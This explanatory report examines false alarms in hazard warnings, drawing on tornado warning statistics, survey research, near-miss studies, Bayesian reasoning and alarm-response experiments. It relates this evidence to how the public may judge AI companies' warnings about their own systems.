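# False alarms in hazard warnings and what they imply for AI developers' danger claims

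## Hazard warnings, false alarms and the question they raise for AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have warned the public that their own systems could do great harm. If that harm does not visibly occur, will people ignore the next warning? Researchers have studied a similar question for decades in warnings of tornadoes, hurricanes, floods, tsunamis and epidemics. They call a warning a false alarm if the event it warned of does not happen. The false alarm effect, or cry-wolf effect, occurs when false alarms make people less responsive to later warnings. Most of the evidence concerns hazards that arrive within minutes or days of a warning, so applying it to AI requires a separate argument.

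A developer danger claim is a public statement by an AI company or its leaders that its own or similar systems pose a serious danger. The term applies whatever the motive and whether or not the danger proves real. It therefore includes OpenAI's warnings about its language model GPT-2 and Anthropic's warnings about its model Claude Mythos Preview. Some critics have called these warnings false alarms.

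### Counting false alarms

Tornado warnings in the United States have an unusually complete record. When a National Weather Service forecaster judges that a tornado is imminent or already on the ground, the local office issues a warning for a stated area and period, commonly 30 or 45 minutes, and most people inside the area should shelter at once. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) describes how the service scores itself. There are four possible results, depending on whether the service issued a warning and whether a tornado came. Suppose an office divides its record into 10,000 periods. It issues a warning in 100 of them, and a tornado comes in 26 of those. Another 10 tornadoes come without a warning, and the remaining 9,890 periods have neither a warning nor a tornado.

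| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 26 hits | 74 false alarms | 100 |
| **No warning** | 10 missed events | 9,890 correct silences | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 36 | 9,964 | 10,000 |

The false alarm ratio (FAR) is the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings, here 74 out of 100, or 74%. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of periods without a tornado, here 74 out of 9,964, or about 0.74%. Both figures describe the same office in the same years, and they differ so much because tornadoes are rare. Periods without a tornado outnumber periods with one by 277 to 1, so a forecaster who wrongly warns in fewer than one in a hundred tornado-free periods still produces almost three false alarms for every hit.

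Specialists also confuse the two terms. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrected an earlier article that had used "rate" for "ratio". It also reported that ten of 26 articles checked in the American Meteorological Society's journals used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

The false alarm ratio (FAR) is more useful than the false alarm rate for studying listeners, because people hear warnings but don't notice when forecasters are right not to issue one. The rate also depends on what counts as an occasion for silence. To define those occasions, Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, assumed that one in ten of the situations in which forecasters consider a warning produces a tornado, a figure they call arbitrary. On that assumption, the 36 tornadoes in the table correspond to 360 such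 situations, 324 of which produced no tornado. The office's false alarm rate is then 23% instead of 0.74%, while its FAR is still 74%.

The invented office resembles the real National Weather Service. Trainor and colleagues report that 74% of US tornado warnings over a five-year period were false alarms. The service now aims for 71% or less. In *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, an assessment for the US Commerce Department's inspector general, Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) report that the service met that target in nine of the twelve years after fiscal year 2011. They also found that FAR differs a good deal between local offices, even where tornadoes are about equally common, so people in two similar towns may experience quite different FARs.

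### Why fewer false alarms mean more missed events

A forecaster who never warned would raise no false alarms but would miss all 36 tornadoes in the table. Warning all the time would catch every tornado but push the FAR to 99.6%. Practical policies lie between these extremes, and signal detection theory, the mathematics of yes-or-no decisions on noisy evidence, describes the trade-off between false alarms and missed events in choosing among them.

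In a simple model of warning decisions, the forecaster reduces everything known about a storm to a single score, the weight of evidence for a tornado. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to score higher than storms that do not, but the two groups overlap. The forecaster warns whenever the score passes a cutoff, which corresponds to the warning threshold, the probability of harm above which the forecaster issues a warning. In the simplest version of the model, each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, and the forecaster's skill, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Better radar or better science moves the curves apart, which can reduce both missed tornadoes and false alarms. Changing the threshold does not move the curves, so it can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

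With 360 doubtful situations, the invented office's 26 hits and 74 false alarms imply a d′ of about 1.3, within the range of 1 to 1.35 that Brooks and Correia give for the real service in 2008–11. If the office raises its threshold until it issues 49 false alarms instead of 74, its hits fall from 26 to about 22 at the same skill. The public gets 25 fewer needless warnings, but four more tornadoes strike without warning. The FAR falls by only five percentage points, to 69%, while the share of tornadoes with a warning falls by eleven, from 72% to 61%. Brooks and Correia derive about the same tradeoff for the real service, where each point cut from a FAR near 75% lowers detection by roughly two points.

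This is why the existence and size of the false alarm effect matter so much. If people respond to each warning on its merits, the higher threshold spares them some unnecessary time in the basement but leaves four more tornadoes without a warning. If false alarms do make people less likely to respond, the higher threshold might still protect more people, but only if the response rate rises substantially. With 22 tornadoes warned instead of 26, the share of people who take shelter when warned must rise by about 18%, say from 50% to 59%, just to keep as many people sheltered. The best threshold also depends on what protection costs and what it saves, the two quantities in the cost–loss model of warning decisions. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated the costs of false alarms and missed events for tornado warnings.

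The service seems to have made this exchange in practice. Brooks and Correia found that it warned in advance of about a quarter of tornadoes in 1986 and about two thirds by the early 2000s. The share then held steady for a decade and dropped to about half in 2013–16. The FAR also fell, but by less. The tornadoes of those later years were about as strong as those of the years just before and stayed on the ground about as long, and the estimated skill hardly changed. Warnings of severe thunderstorms, which had not drawn similar complaints about false alarms, showed little or no change. The deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, above all the one in Joplin, Missouri, were followed by calls to reduce false alarms, and Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters raised their threshold for warning after those calls.

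That conclusion is inferred from the pattern of the warnings, and no document in their article records a decision to warn less. Part of the drop came from shortening the standard warning from 45 minutes to 30. The people Bewley and colleagues interviewed acknowledged that performance had declined, but the evaluators could not establish why. The lost warnings were also mostly for weak tornadoes, so the loss was less serious than the percentages alone suggest. Even so, the break in 2012 makes it hard to believe that worry about false alarms has no consequences, whatever false alarms themselves do to the public.

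### The cry-wolf hypothesis

The cry-wolf hypothesis holds that each false alarm lowers the credibility of the next warning, until people stop protecting themselves. It is named after the fable in which villagers ignore a shepherd boy's real alarm because he has shouted "wolf" for fun too often. Trainor and colleagues report that many weather-safety professionals believe the hypothesis, and they trace it to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz.

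Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, reported laboratory experiments on what he called the false alarm effect. They began with a simple threat and added complications one at a time. He measured participants' fear, the protective behaviour they chose and their performance on other tasks. Separate chapters cover the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, protection under time pressure, and whether explaining why an alarm was false can restore credibility. Breznitz judged the main effects fairly strong and reliable.

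In an earlier experiment of this kind, Hess and Breznitz (1971) used heart rate to measure fear while 96 people waited six minutes for an electric shock they could not avoid. Half of them also had to do a stressful task, which stopped 30 seconds before the shock was due, and their heart rates then indicated less fear than those of the people who had only waited. The experiment involved no false alarm, but it shows how finely a laboratory can track a bodily reaction to a threat. That reaction is very different from a household's decision to leave home ahead of a flood. A person can be less frightened by the second alarm than by the first and still go down to the basement. Field studies have since disagreed about whether there is a cry-wolf effect. Trainor and colleagues describe an older literature that mostly found none in hurricanes, tornadoes or floods, and several newer tornado studies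 that did find one.

The fable is a poor model in one respect, because the boy lies. The forecaster whose warnings come true 26 times in 100 may have been honest about the danger the other 74 times. If the villagers stayed at home because they knew the boy was a liar, their behaviour is weak evidence of how people treat an honest warner who is often wrong. The two cases call for different remedies, but a listener who cannot tell which kind of warner is speaking may respond to both in the same way. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research on public response, notes that people may disregard a message when they suspect that the source is holding back part of the truth. They may suspect this even if the source has never raised a false alarm.

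Two other explanations for an ignored warning are easy to confuse with the false alarm effect. Warning fatigue is a loss of attention from too many messages, true or false, as when a resident silences the phone after thirty accurate flood alerts in a month. Complacency is a lack of concern about the hazard itself, and it can occur without any past warnings, as in someone who has just moved to the coast and has never seen a hurricane. A resident who stays in bed because the last three sirens came to nothing shows the false alarm effect. A warning that comes true should undo some of that effect, but it can add to warning fatigue because it is one more message. Raising the threshold for issuing warnings reduces both false alarms and the total number of messages, so if response improves afterwards, the improvement alone does not show whether people had been ignoring warnings because of false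 alarms or fatigue.

### From an unrealised warning to the next response

The false alarm effect, in which a siren with no tornado leads a family to ignore the next siren, requires several steps. First, the event either happens or does not. People then have to judge the warning false. An apparent false alarm is a warning that its audience regards as false, whether or not it was wrong or unreasonable when issued. The share of warnings that people believe were false, the perceived FAR, can therefore differ from the recorded FAR. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London, argues that a properly constructed warning is not refuted when the event doesn't happen, just as fire insurance is not shown to be a mistake when a house never burns. The logic is sound, but whether people reason this way is an empirical question. If they do, the process stops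 there and does not weaken their response to later warnings.

If people do judge the warning false, they may trust the warner less, or they may keep their trust and decide that the hazard is less dangerous than they had thought. Neither change necessarily reduces compliance, which means taking the protective action that a warning recommends. According to the National Academies, people who hear an alert work out what it means, decide whether to believe it and whether it applies to them, look for confirmation, for example by asking neighbours or watching the sky, and choose what to do. They may leave despite doubting the forecast because the whole street is leaving, or stay despite trusting it because a child is not back from school. A survey that finds lower trust therefore doesn't establish lower compliance, and a study that finds lower compliance still has to show that false alarms caused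 it.

False alarms also affect how warners act. In October 2012, as Hurricane Sandy approached the north-eastern United States, a resident in its path told a reporter they feared people would "tune out because of all the false alarms before". Mackie recounts that the National Weather Service had the same worry and used its warning to plead with anyone who thought the storm overhyped to err on the side of caution. Warners can strengthen their wording in this way or raise the threshold for issuing a warning, as in the tornado warnings after 2011. Either adjustment changes the next warnings before any listener has responded to them. A higher threshold brings more missed events, which, like false alarms, can damage trust in the warner.

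## How people decide that a warning was false

The US National Weather Service determines whether each tornado warning came true, but only for its own records. Trainor and colleagues point out that it has no routine way of telling the public that a warning was false, or why, and that it does not publicise each area's FAR. Residents have to judge from the weather on their own street and from what they see on television or hear from neighbours.

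Under the official rule, a tornado warning is false if no tornado forms, if nobody can confirm one, or if the tornado strikes outside the warned area or the warned period (Lim, Liu and Egnoto 2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*). People affected by the storm may judge the warning differently. If a warned storm produces no tornado but its winds tear the roof off a barn, the weather service records a false alarm, though the farmer may well think the warning was right. Townspeople who saw only rain may remember a false alarm even though a tornado crossed empty fields ten miles away, inside the warned area, and the service recorded a hit. According to earlier research that Lim and colleagues cite, some residents of the southern United States even count a tornado watch, which means only that conditions favour tornadoes, as a false alarm if no tornado clearly appears.

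### What people mean by a false alarm

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews with households after 17 weather events, each within about a month of the storm. Among other questions, they asked respondents to describe a false alarm in their own words. Coders sorted the answers into six groups.

| What respondents took a false alarm to be | Share | Example |
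|---|---|---|
| A justified alert that did not come true | 41.1% | "they thought it would form into a tornado but it didn't" |
| An alert without good cause | 35.2% | "tornado spotter thought they saw a tornado and was wrong" |
| No meaningful answer | 8.5% | "couldn't say" |
| A test or malfunction of the warning system | 6.8% | a forecaster "hit a wrong button" |
| Nothing happened, with no further detail | 6.1% | "nothing materializes" |
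| There is no such thing | 2.3% | "there really is no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes" |

Most people in the two largest groups would agree that the predicted tornado did not come. They differ about blame, which the question did not mention and the official FAR does not take into account. The 35.2% who described an alert without good cause ranged from people who meant an honest mistake to people who spoke of deliberate lies. One respondent said of the warners, "they lied to us and they don't know what they're talking about".

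These shares are rough because only 11% of the sampled households took part, all by landline, and women and people over 65 were overrepresented. But a split this wide would probably appear in a better sample too, and it makes any survey about false alarms harder to interpret. Two people who lived through the same storms could disagree about how common false alarms are locally. Someone who counts every warning that no tornado followed would say they are common, while someone who takes the term to mean a lie or a blunder might say they are rare, because they regard most of those warnings as reasonable.

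The survey's evidence for that idea is mixed. In a regression that controlled for trust, age and other factors, people who defined a false alarm as unjustified gave lower ratings of how often false alarms happened, but in the simple correlations they gave higher ratings. Trainor and colleagues call the regression result counterintuitive and hard to interpret, and neither result is reliable enough to support a firm conclusion.

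### How many false alarms people think they have had

Trainor and colleagues also asked respondents how frequent false alarms were in their area, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10. Of the respondents, 64.8% answered 1 or 2, though most of the areas had a recorded FAR above 50%. The timing of the calls may have contributed to these low ratings. Fourteen of the 17 events included at least one tornado, so many respondents were asked about false alarms just after a tornado had struck their county.

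Lim and colleagues avoided that problem by selecting participants without regard to recent storms. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states. In two of the surveys, participants rated how frequent false alarms were in their area from 0 to 100, and the average was 39. In the other two, they rated the statement that false alarms "occur frequently" on a similar scale, and the average was 36. The researchers used postal codes to match each participant with their county's warning record over the previous five years. The average county FAR was 87% in one pair of surveys and 88% in the other. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in those years had been false.

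Lim and colleagues conclude that residents think warnings are more accurate than they are. Part of the gap between 39% and 88% may come from the wording, because the surveys asked how frequent false alarms were, while the FAR is the share of warnings that are false. The average participant's county had received between twelve and thirteen tornado warnings in five years, of which about eleven would have been false at the average ratio. That is roughly two false alarms a year for the whole county, and many would have covered only part of it, so a resident could correctly call them infrequent.

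Participants' accuracy ratings are another reason to think the 39% is at best a loose measure of perceived FAR. Participants rated the accuracy of tornado alerts at about 64 or 65 out of 100, which seems consistent with a perceived FAR in the high thirties, but individuals' answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. If both questions measured the same belief, people who gave a high rating for false alarms should have given a low one for accuracy. The correlations between the two ratings were instead 0.079 and 0.033, close to zero and, if anything, positive.

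The comparison between counties is more informative, because everyone in it answered the same question. If people kept even a rough tally, those in counties with worse records should have reported more false alarms. The correlations between the recorded FAR and the public's ratings were 0.013 and 0.009, and neither differed significantly from zero. The larger would account for less than 0.02% of the variation in people's answers. A real link might be hard to detect here, because most of the counties had ratios near the top of the scale and a dozen warnings give only a rough estimate of a county's ratio. Still, with nearly 2,000 people in each comparison, a strong link would have shown up.

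A county's recorded FAR may be weakly linked to its residents' ratings. Trainor and colleagues found a small positive correlation of 0.075 between the two, but it disappeared in their regression. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) compared survey answers with the weather service's archives and concluded that people's views of accuracy depend partly on what has happened where they live. The recorded FAR seems to be one of many influences on public opinion, and a minor one.

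Trust was a better predictor of people's false-alarm ratings. In the regression by Trainor and colleagues, each step up a five-point scale of trust in local weather providers was associated with about 25% lower odds of a higher rating. People may forgive or overlook the failures of a forecaster they trust. Equally, people who have noticed few failures may come to trust the forecaster. Trainor and colleagues expect trust and perceived false alarms to influence each other, but a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two effects. So if people who report many false alarms also ignore warnings, this may not support the cry-wolf hypothesis, because distrust with another cause may have led them to report more false alarms.

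### Relief after a false alarm

Lim and colleagues asked participants how often they felt each of 17 emotions during a tornado warning and after one that proved false. On a five-point scale, relief was 1.63 points higher after the false alarm and gratitude was 1.38 points higher. Fear, uneasiness and anxiety each fell by more than a point. Anger, which the fable's villagers feel when they find no wolf, barely changed (0.03 points), and contempt and disgust also stayed about the same. Embarrassment, guilt and shame rose by only about a tenth of a point.

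Some of this was to be expected, since almost anyone feels more relief after a danger has passed than during it. The answers also don't show whom people were grateful to, and someone thankful that their house is still standing may think no better of the forecaster. The finding about anger is more useful, because if people commonly took a false alarm as an insult or a waste of their evening, they should have reported more anger afterwards than during the warning, and on average they did not. A minority may still have been furious, perhaps including some who think forecasters lie.

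### Close calls

The official score leaves out much that people care about. Under it, a tornado warning is a false alarm if the storm dissolves into drizzle, if a funnel cloud passes over the town without touching the ground, if a tornado touches down a mile outside the warned area, or if one touches down five minutes after the warning expires. In the last three cases, the warning told people something true about the danger they were in.

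In 2007, Barnes and colleagues proposed placing warnings along a continuum instead of scoring them as hits or misses. A close call would fall between a fully accurate warning and a completely unfounded one. Trainor and colleagues see support for this idea in their respondents' answers, because many people distinguished a reasonable forecast that failed from a plain error. They suggest that less rigid categories might reduce the public's need to find someone to blame and help people understand how uncertain forecasts are.

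The proposal requires someone to decide what counts as a close call, and the forecasters who know most about the storm also have the most to gain from a loose definition. A funnel cloud a mile away is easy to classify, but rotation on radar that never produced a funnel is harder. A forecaster who counted every such storm as a close call could reduce the FAR almost to zero without improving any warnings. The yes-or-no score is crude but much harder to manipulate. A weather service could keep using it to measure its own performance and still tell residents the next morning how near the tornado came.

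### Lucky or safe?

People who agree that they had a close call can still draw opposite lessons from it. In *Close encounters*, Robin Dillon describes a near miss as an event in which a person has good reason to expect disaster and escapes by chance, as when a hurricane weakens just before it reaches the city or a stand of trees shields one house from a mudslide. Dillon calls the event a vulnerable near miss when a resident thinks "We were lucky", because the escape reveals how exposed the resident was. She calls it a resilient near miss when a resident thinks "We were safe". In her research, people who thought they had been lucky were more likely to take precautions against the next hazard than people who thought they had been safe.

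Whether it is a mistake to take a near miss as a sign of safety depends on why the disaster did not happen. Suppose each big storm has a one-in-four chance of flooding a certain house, regardless of earlier storms. If the house stays dry in one storm, the chance of flooding in the next is still one in four, and insurance is worth as much as before. But if the house stayed dry because it stands on higher ground than the flood map shows, that is real evidence of safety, and the owner is right to worry less.

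Dillon and her colleagues Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin tested cases in which people escaped harm by luck. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a press release about their 2011 article, describes two experiments. In one, people who had a near miss with flood damage chose less flood insurance than people who had not, and some chose none. In the other, people who had earlier escaped a disaster by chance were less willing to evacuate ahead of a possible hurricane. Both experiments included risk analysis professionals as well as members of the public, and the professionals showed the same pattern. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) links this effect to the puzzle of why people are so often unprepared for disasters caused by hazards they know well.

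A later experiment indicates that people are less reassured by a near miss when it had visible bad consequences. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, presented participants with a hurricane threat. Some learned of an earlier near miss that had done no harm, some of one with conspicuous bad consequences, and some of no near miss at all. Participants who learned of the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups. They also reported more general optimism, which statistically accounted for part of the difference, but their appetite for risk was the same as the other groups'.

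Dillon believes that a near miss changes how dangerous a hazard feels but not how likely people think it is. If she is right, a forecaster who only repeats the odds after a near miss is telling people what they already believe. She recommends describing the harm that almost happened.

Personality also plays a part. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal as a Psychological Trait* presents the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale, a questionnaire that measures how strongly a person tends towards one reading or the other. Its developers tested 21 items on 298 people recruited online and kept ten. Scores predicted how people responded to a disaster scenario, so two neighbours could interpret the same storm differently before anyone had explained it to them.

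The evidence on how people interpret near misses is less clear than AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace-safety professionals, claims. The article says research unequivocally shows that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, and that most people take them for false alarms until something bad happens. But the experiments used imagined hazards, and at least one study of a real one had a more complicated result. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* compares residents' answers before and after a fire that came close. Their perception of the risk fell, as the experiments would predict, but their intentions to take nine protective measures rose. They may not have carried out those intentions.

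### What a warning needs before anyone can call it false

Listeners can check a tornado warning in detail because it names an event, an area and a period of time. It gives no probability, since the forecaster either issues a warning or stays silent. Lim and colleagues cite Roulston and Smith's argument that yes-or-no forecasts contain a hidden assumption about how many false alarms people will tolerate, whereas a probability lets listeners decide for themselves. The lack of a probability may also contribute to the dispute over blame. If a quarter of warnings come true, a person who expects roughly those odds can think a failed warning was justified, while one who took the siren to mean that a tornado was almost certain will think somebody made a mistake.

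Warnings about AI can leave out much more of the detail needed to check them. Suppose an AI company instead announced a 20% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system acting without human instructions would cut off electricity to at least 100,000 homes in the European Union for a day or longer. On New Year's Day 2029, the company's admirers and critics could agree on whether this had happened, though investigators might still argue about whether the system had acted without instructions.

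The company might instead warn only of "serious harm" to Europe's electricity supply, without naming a precise event. If a faulty AI tool then led a grid operator to black out one small town for twenty minutes in 2027, the company could say that its warning came true, and a critic could say that this was nothing like what people were told to fear. If the warning named the event but not the place, a reader in São Paulo may think a blackout in Brazil proved it right, while a reader in Vienna who assumed it was about Europe may not.

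If a company warns of a blackout without giving a date, a critic can call the warning false in 2029 and the company can reply that the blackout may still come. They can have the same argument in 2039, because an undated warning can still come true and nobody can ever show that it is false. Listeners will set their own deadlines, so an impatient listener will count a false alarm years before a patient one does.

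Finally, suppose the company gives the event, place and date but says only that AI "could" cause the blackout. One listener takes this to mean "probably will" and another takes it to mean "we can't rule it out". If there is no blackout, the first listener will consider the warning a false alarm, while the second will see no reason to think the company was wrong. A warning that gives no specific event, place, date or probability, such as "AI could do terrible damage", leaves each listener to decide what would make it false as well as whether that has happened.

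If 2028 ends without the blackout, the warning was a false alarm in the sense that the event did not follow. (Grid operators might have prevented it by acting on the warning, which is a separate difficulty.) But if the company gave the blackout a 20% chance, its absence is very weak evidence that the company exaggerated, because an event with that probability fails to happen four times out of five. People could learn more from a longer record. Forecasters are calibrated if the events to which they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If a calibrated company issued twenty unrelated warnings at 20%, about four should come true, and the chance that none would is only about 1%. A critic who could point to twenty such warnings, none of which came true, would have a strong case that the company's probabilities were too high.

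## How a run of false alarms changes belief

Few listeners have twenty comparable warnings to judge from. More often they have heard a handful, none of which came true, and must decide how much to believe the next one. Probability theory shows how much an ideal reasoner would believe it, and laboratory experiments show how far real people depart from that.

### What a rational listener should infer

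Suppose a town gets a new flood-warning service, and one resident thinks two possibilities are equally likely. Either each warning has a 10% chance of coming true, or the warnings are empty and no flood will ever follow one. The service then issues a warning, and no flood follows.

Suppose a resident thinks a service's warnings are equally likely to be empty, so that none comes true, or genuine, so that each has a 10% chance of coming true. A false alarm is certain if the warnings are empty and 90% likely if they are genuine. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, she should multiply the odds that the warnings are genuine by 0.9 after each false alarm. After five, the odds have fallen from even to 0.59 to 1 (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), so the probability that the warnings are genuine is 0.59 ÷ 1.59, or about 37%. After ten, it is about 26%. It takes 28 false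 alarms in a row to bring it below 5%.

The result would be very different if the service had claimed a higher chance each time. The table shows how strongly the resident should believe the service's claim, given a starting belief of 50% in every case.

| Chance claimed for each warning | After 1 false alarm | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 3% | 0.1% |
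| 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.001% | practically 0 |

The river behaved the same way in every row, but the service claimed a different level of confidence in each, and that determines how much damage a run of false alarms does. Five false alarms slightly weaken a claim of 10% but nearly refute a claim of 90%. Vague wording can therefore damage a service's credibility, because a resident who hears "could" as 90% when the forecasters meant 10% will judge them as if they had claimed 90%.

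A warning that comes true raises belief, and when the claimed chance is low, it raises belief much more than a single false alarm lowers it. Suppose a flood would follow an empty warning 1% of the time, by coincidence. Ten false alarms then lower the resident's belief in the service from 50% to 28%. If a flood follows the eleventh warning, her belief rises to 79%, because the flood was ten times as likely if the warnings were genuine.

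Whether she should act also depends on the cost–loss ratio, the cost of protective action divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose her ratio for carrying the furniture upstairs is 4%. At the start she gives the next warning a 5% chance of coming true, half of 10%, so the effort is worthwhile. After four false alarms the chance is just under 4%, and the effort is no longer worthwhile. Her belief in the service has fallen only from 50% to about 40%, but she has gone from acting on every warning to acting on none. A neighbour with more valuable furniture and a ratio of 2% should still carry it upstairs after ten false alarms.

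These calculations assume the risk is the same at every warning. If it rises between warnings, earlier false alarms are weaker evidence about the next warning.

### Answering alarms as often as they prove true

People can learn how reliable an alarm is from experience, without knowing Bayes' rule. Psychologists call this frequency learning. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms proved true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% answered nearly all alarms or nearly none. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the article, reports that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main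 task also changed response rates modestly.

Probability matching shows that people notice how reliable alarms are, but it is a poor way to use that knowledge. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers all of them is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time, because 75% of the alarms they ignore are true and 25% of those they answer are false. If only 25% of alarms are true, it is best to ignore them all when a wasted response is as bad as a missed emergency. But when a missed emergency is far worse, as it usually is with tornadoes, it may still be best to answer every alarm.

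Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, put 56 students in charge of a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm signalled that a container of the product was faulty. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group, and after a practice round the experimenters told each student the exact figures. When half the alarms or fewer were true, the average response again looked like matching, but individual responses varied widely. Of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered almost all of them.

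The students who ignored the alarms had good reasons to do so. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so when most alarms were false, ignoring them earned the most points. It also left more time for the other task. An extreme cry-wolf effect can therefore be a sensible response to the incentives, even though it would be dangerous in a real plant.

In a second experiment, 80 other students could check whether an alarm was true before responding. Each check took about eight seconds away from their other work. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked nearly all of them. A heavier workload changed their behavior, but lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference. The students were also more willing to risk a needless response than a missed fault, although the penalty in points was the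 same for both.

A person who has stopped taking alarms at face value may still respond to them by looking for confirmation. If there is nothing to check, the person can judge the alarm only by its record. Manzey and colleagues found students ignoring alarms altogether under those conditions.

### Paying for protection against an extreme season

Control-room operators have only seconds to decide how to respond to an alarm. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) caution against assuming that people treat weather warnings the same way, because people usually have longer to think about a weather warning. Their online experiment with 2,000 residents of the United Kingdom is the most direct test of how a run of false alarms affects the response to a forecast.

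Each participant played ten rounds, each representing a season. They started every season with 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if there was extreme weather and they had no protection. A forecast gave the probability of an extreme season and carried a warning if that probability was 60% or more. Participants then named the most they would pay for full protection. The computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much bought protection at that price. The offer determined whether participants bought protection but not what they paid, so they had no reason to misstate the most they would pay. After each round they learned whether the season had been extreme, and at the end the computer picked one season to determine their payment.

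The experimenters rotated participants through three forecasting systems, assigning each person on finishing the instructions. Nobody knew about the rotation, so the assignment was as good as random. One system stated the true probabilities, another exaggerated many low risks and so produced false alarms, and the third understated high risks and so produced missed events. Participants knew only that they had been given some forecasting model and had to judge its accuracy from nine seasons of experience. In the tenth season all three systems gave accurate forecasts, so any difference in behaviour came from the systems' earlier records. The table gives each group's averages. The counts and the FAR are calculated from the shares of seasons that Hembach-Stunden and colleagues report.

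| Forecasting system | False alarms in nine seasons | Missed events in nine seasons | FAR | Offer after a warning | Offer after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.2 | 1.2 | 25% | 330 points | 170 points |
| Prone to false alarms | 4.3 | 1.3 | 58% | 305 points | 170 points |
| Prone to missed events | 1.2 | 4.2 | 81% | 349 points | 202 points |

After a warning, people who had experienced more false alarms offered 25 points (about 8%) less. Because the experimenters controlled the warnings' record, they can attribute this false alarm effect to the record. The effect was small, with a standardised size (the difference between the average offers divided by the spread of individual offers) of d = −0.20. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from the accurate group would outbid one from the false-alarm group only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if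 there were no difference.

The effect is also small compared with what the warnings' track record alone would justify. In the false-alarm group, only about 42% of warnings came true. A risk-neutral person who relied on that record instead of the stated probabilities would have offered about 210 points. The group offered 305, much closer to the 362 that the tenth season's forecasts justified on average. The comparison is rough, because seven or eight warnings are a short record and risk aversion would raise anyone's offer. Still, participants seem to have discounted the forecasts a little but otherwise kept believing them.

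Their response to the stated probability supports the same conclusion. People offered more when the forecast gave a higher chance of an extreme season, and in most comparisons the stated probability affected offers more than the forecast's past accuracy did. Participants who had experienced many false alarms had lost some confidence in warnings, but they still distinguished a 60% forecast from an 85% one and raised their offers as steeply as participants who had received accurate forecasts.

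The third system's results are harder to fit into the fable. Its warnings had the worst FAR, yet its participants offered more for protection after a warning than either of the other groups did. They had received only one or two warnings in nine seasons, too few to show how bad the ratio was, and had seen about four extreme seasons come without a warning. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues suggest that these participants concluded that the system generally understated the danger. The group trusted its forecasts less than the accurate group did but still paid more for protection. So distrust lowers compliance only if people think the forecaster exaggerates.

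### Why slightly fewer false alarms did not help

Every forecast in that experiment stated a probability, but many real warnings only tell people what to do. An instruction without a probability can sound like a claim of certainty, and a few false alarms badly damage the credibility of such a claim.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found that people respond differently to a forecast given as a probability than to one given as a recommendation. Students played 100 rounds in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of the loss and others saw only a recommendation. When paying cost 75 tokens, taking the risk was usually the better choice, and a forecast was useful mainly for identifying the exceptions. Recommendations were less effective than probabilities at persuading students to pay in those exceptional rounds. The cry-wolf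 effect was also more strongly associated with recommendations, which Bolton and Katok attribute to their "false certainty". The problem persisted even though the experimenters had told students that the advice would pay off on average but would sometimes be wrong.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied how often advice to salt roads turned out to be a false alarm. The final analysis included 354 students, who managed winter road maintenance for an imaginary town. On each of 60 nights, a student could spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salt or leave the roads untreated and pay a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore saved money, on average, whenever the chance of freezing exceeded 20%. Students with larger final balances could win a small amount of real money.

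A computerised aid advised most participants whether to salt. Depending on the group, its threshold for recommending salt was a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing. Half the groups at each threshold also saw the probability of freezing. A control group received a temperature forecast but no advice. All groups had the same weather, with 18 freezing nights. The table combines the groups at each threshold. Its figures come from LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which describes the experiment in more detail. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students agreed with the advice no more often than people who had never seen it.

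| Warning threshold | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | FAR | Freezing nights without advice to salt | Compliance score | Trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 2.33 |
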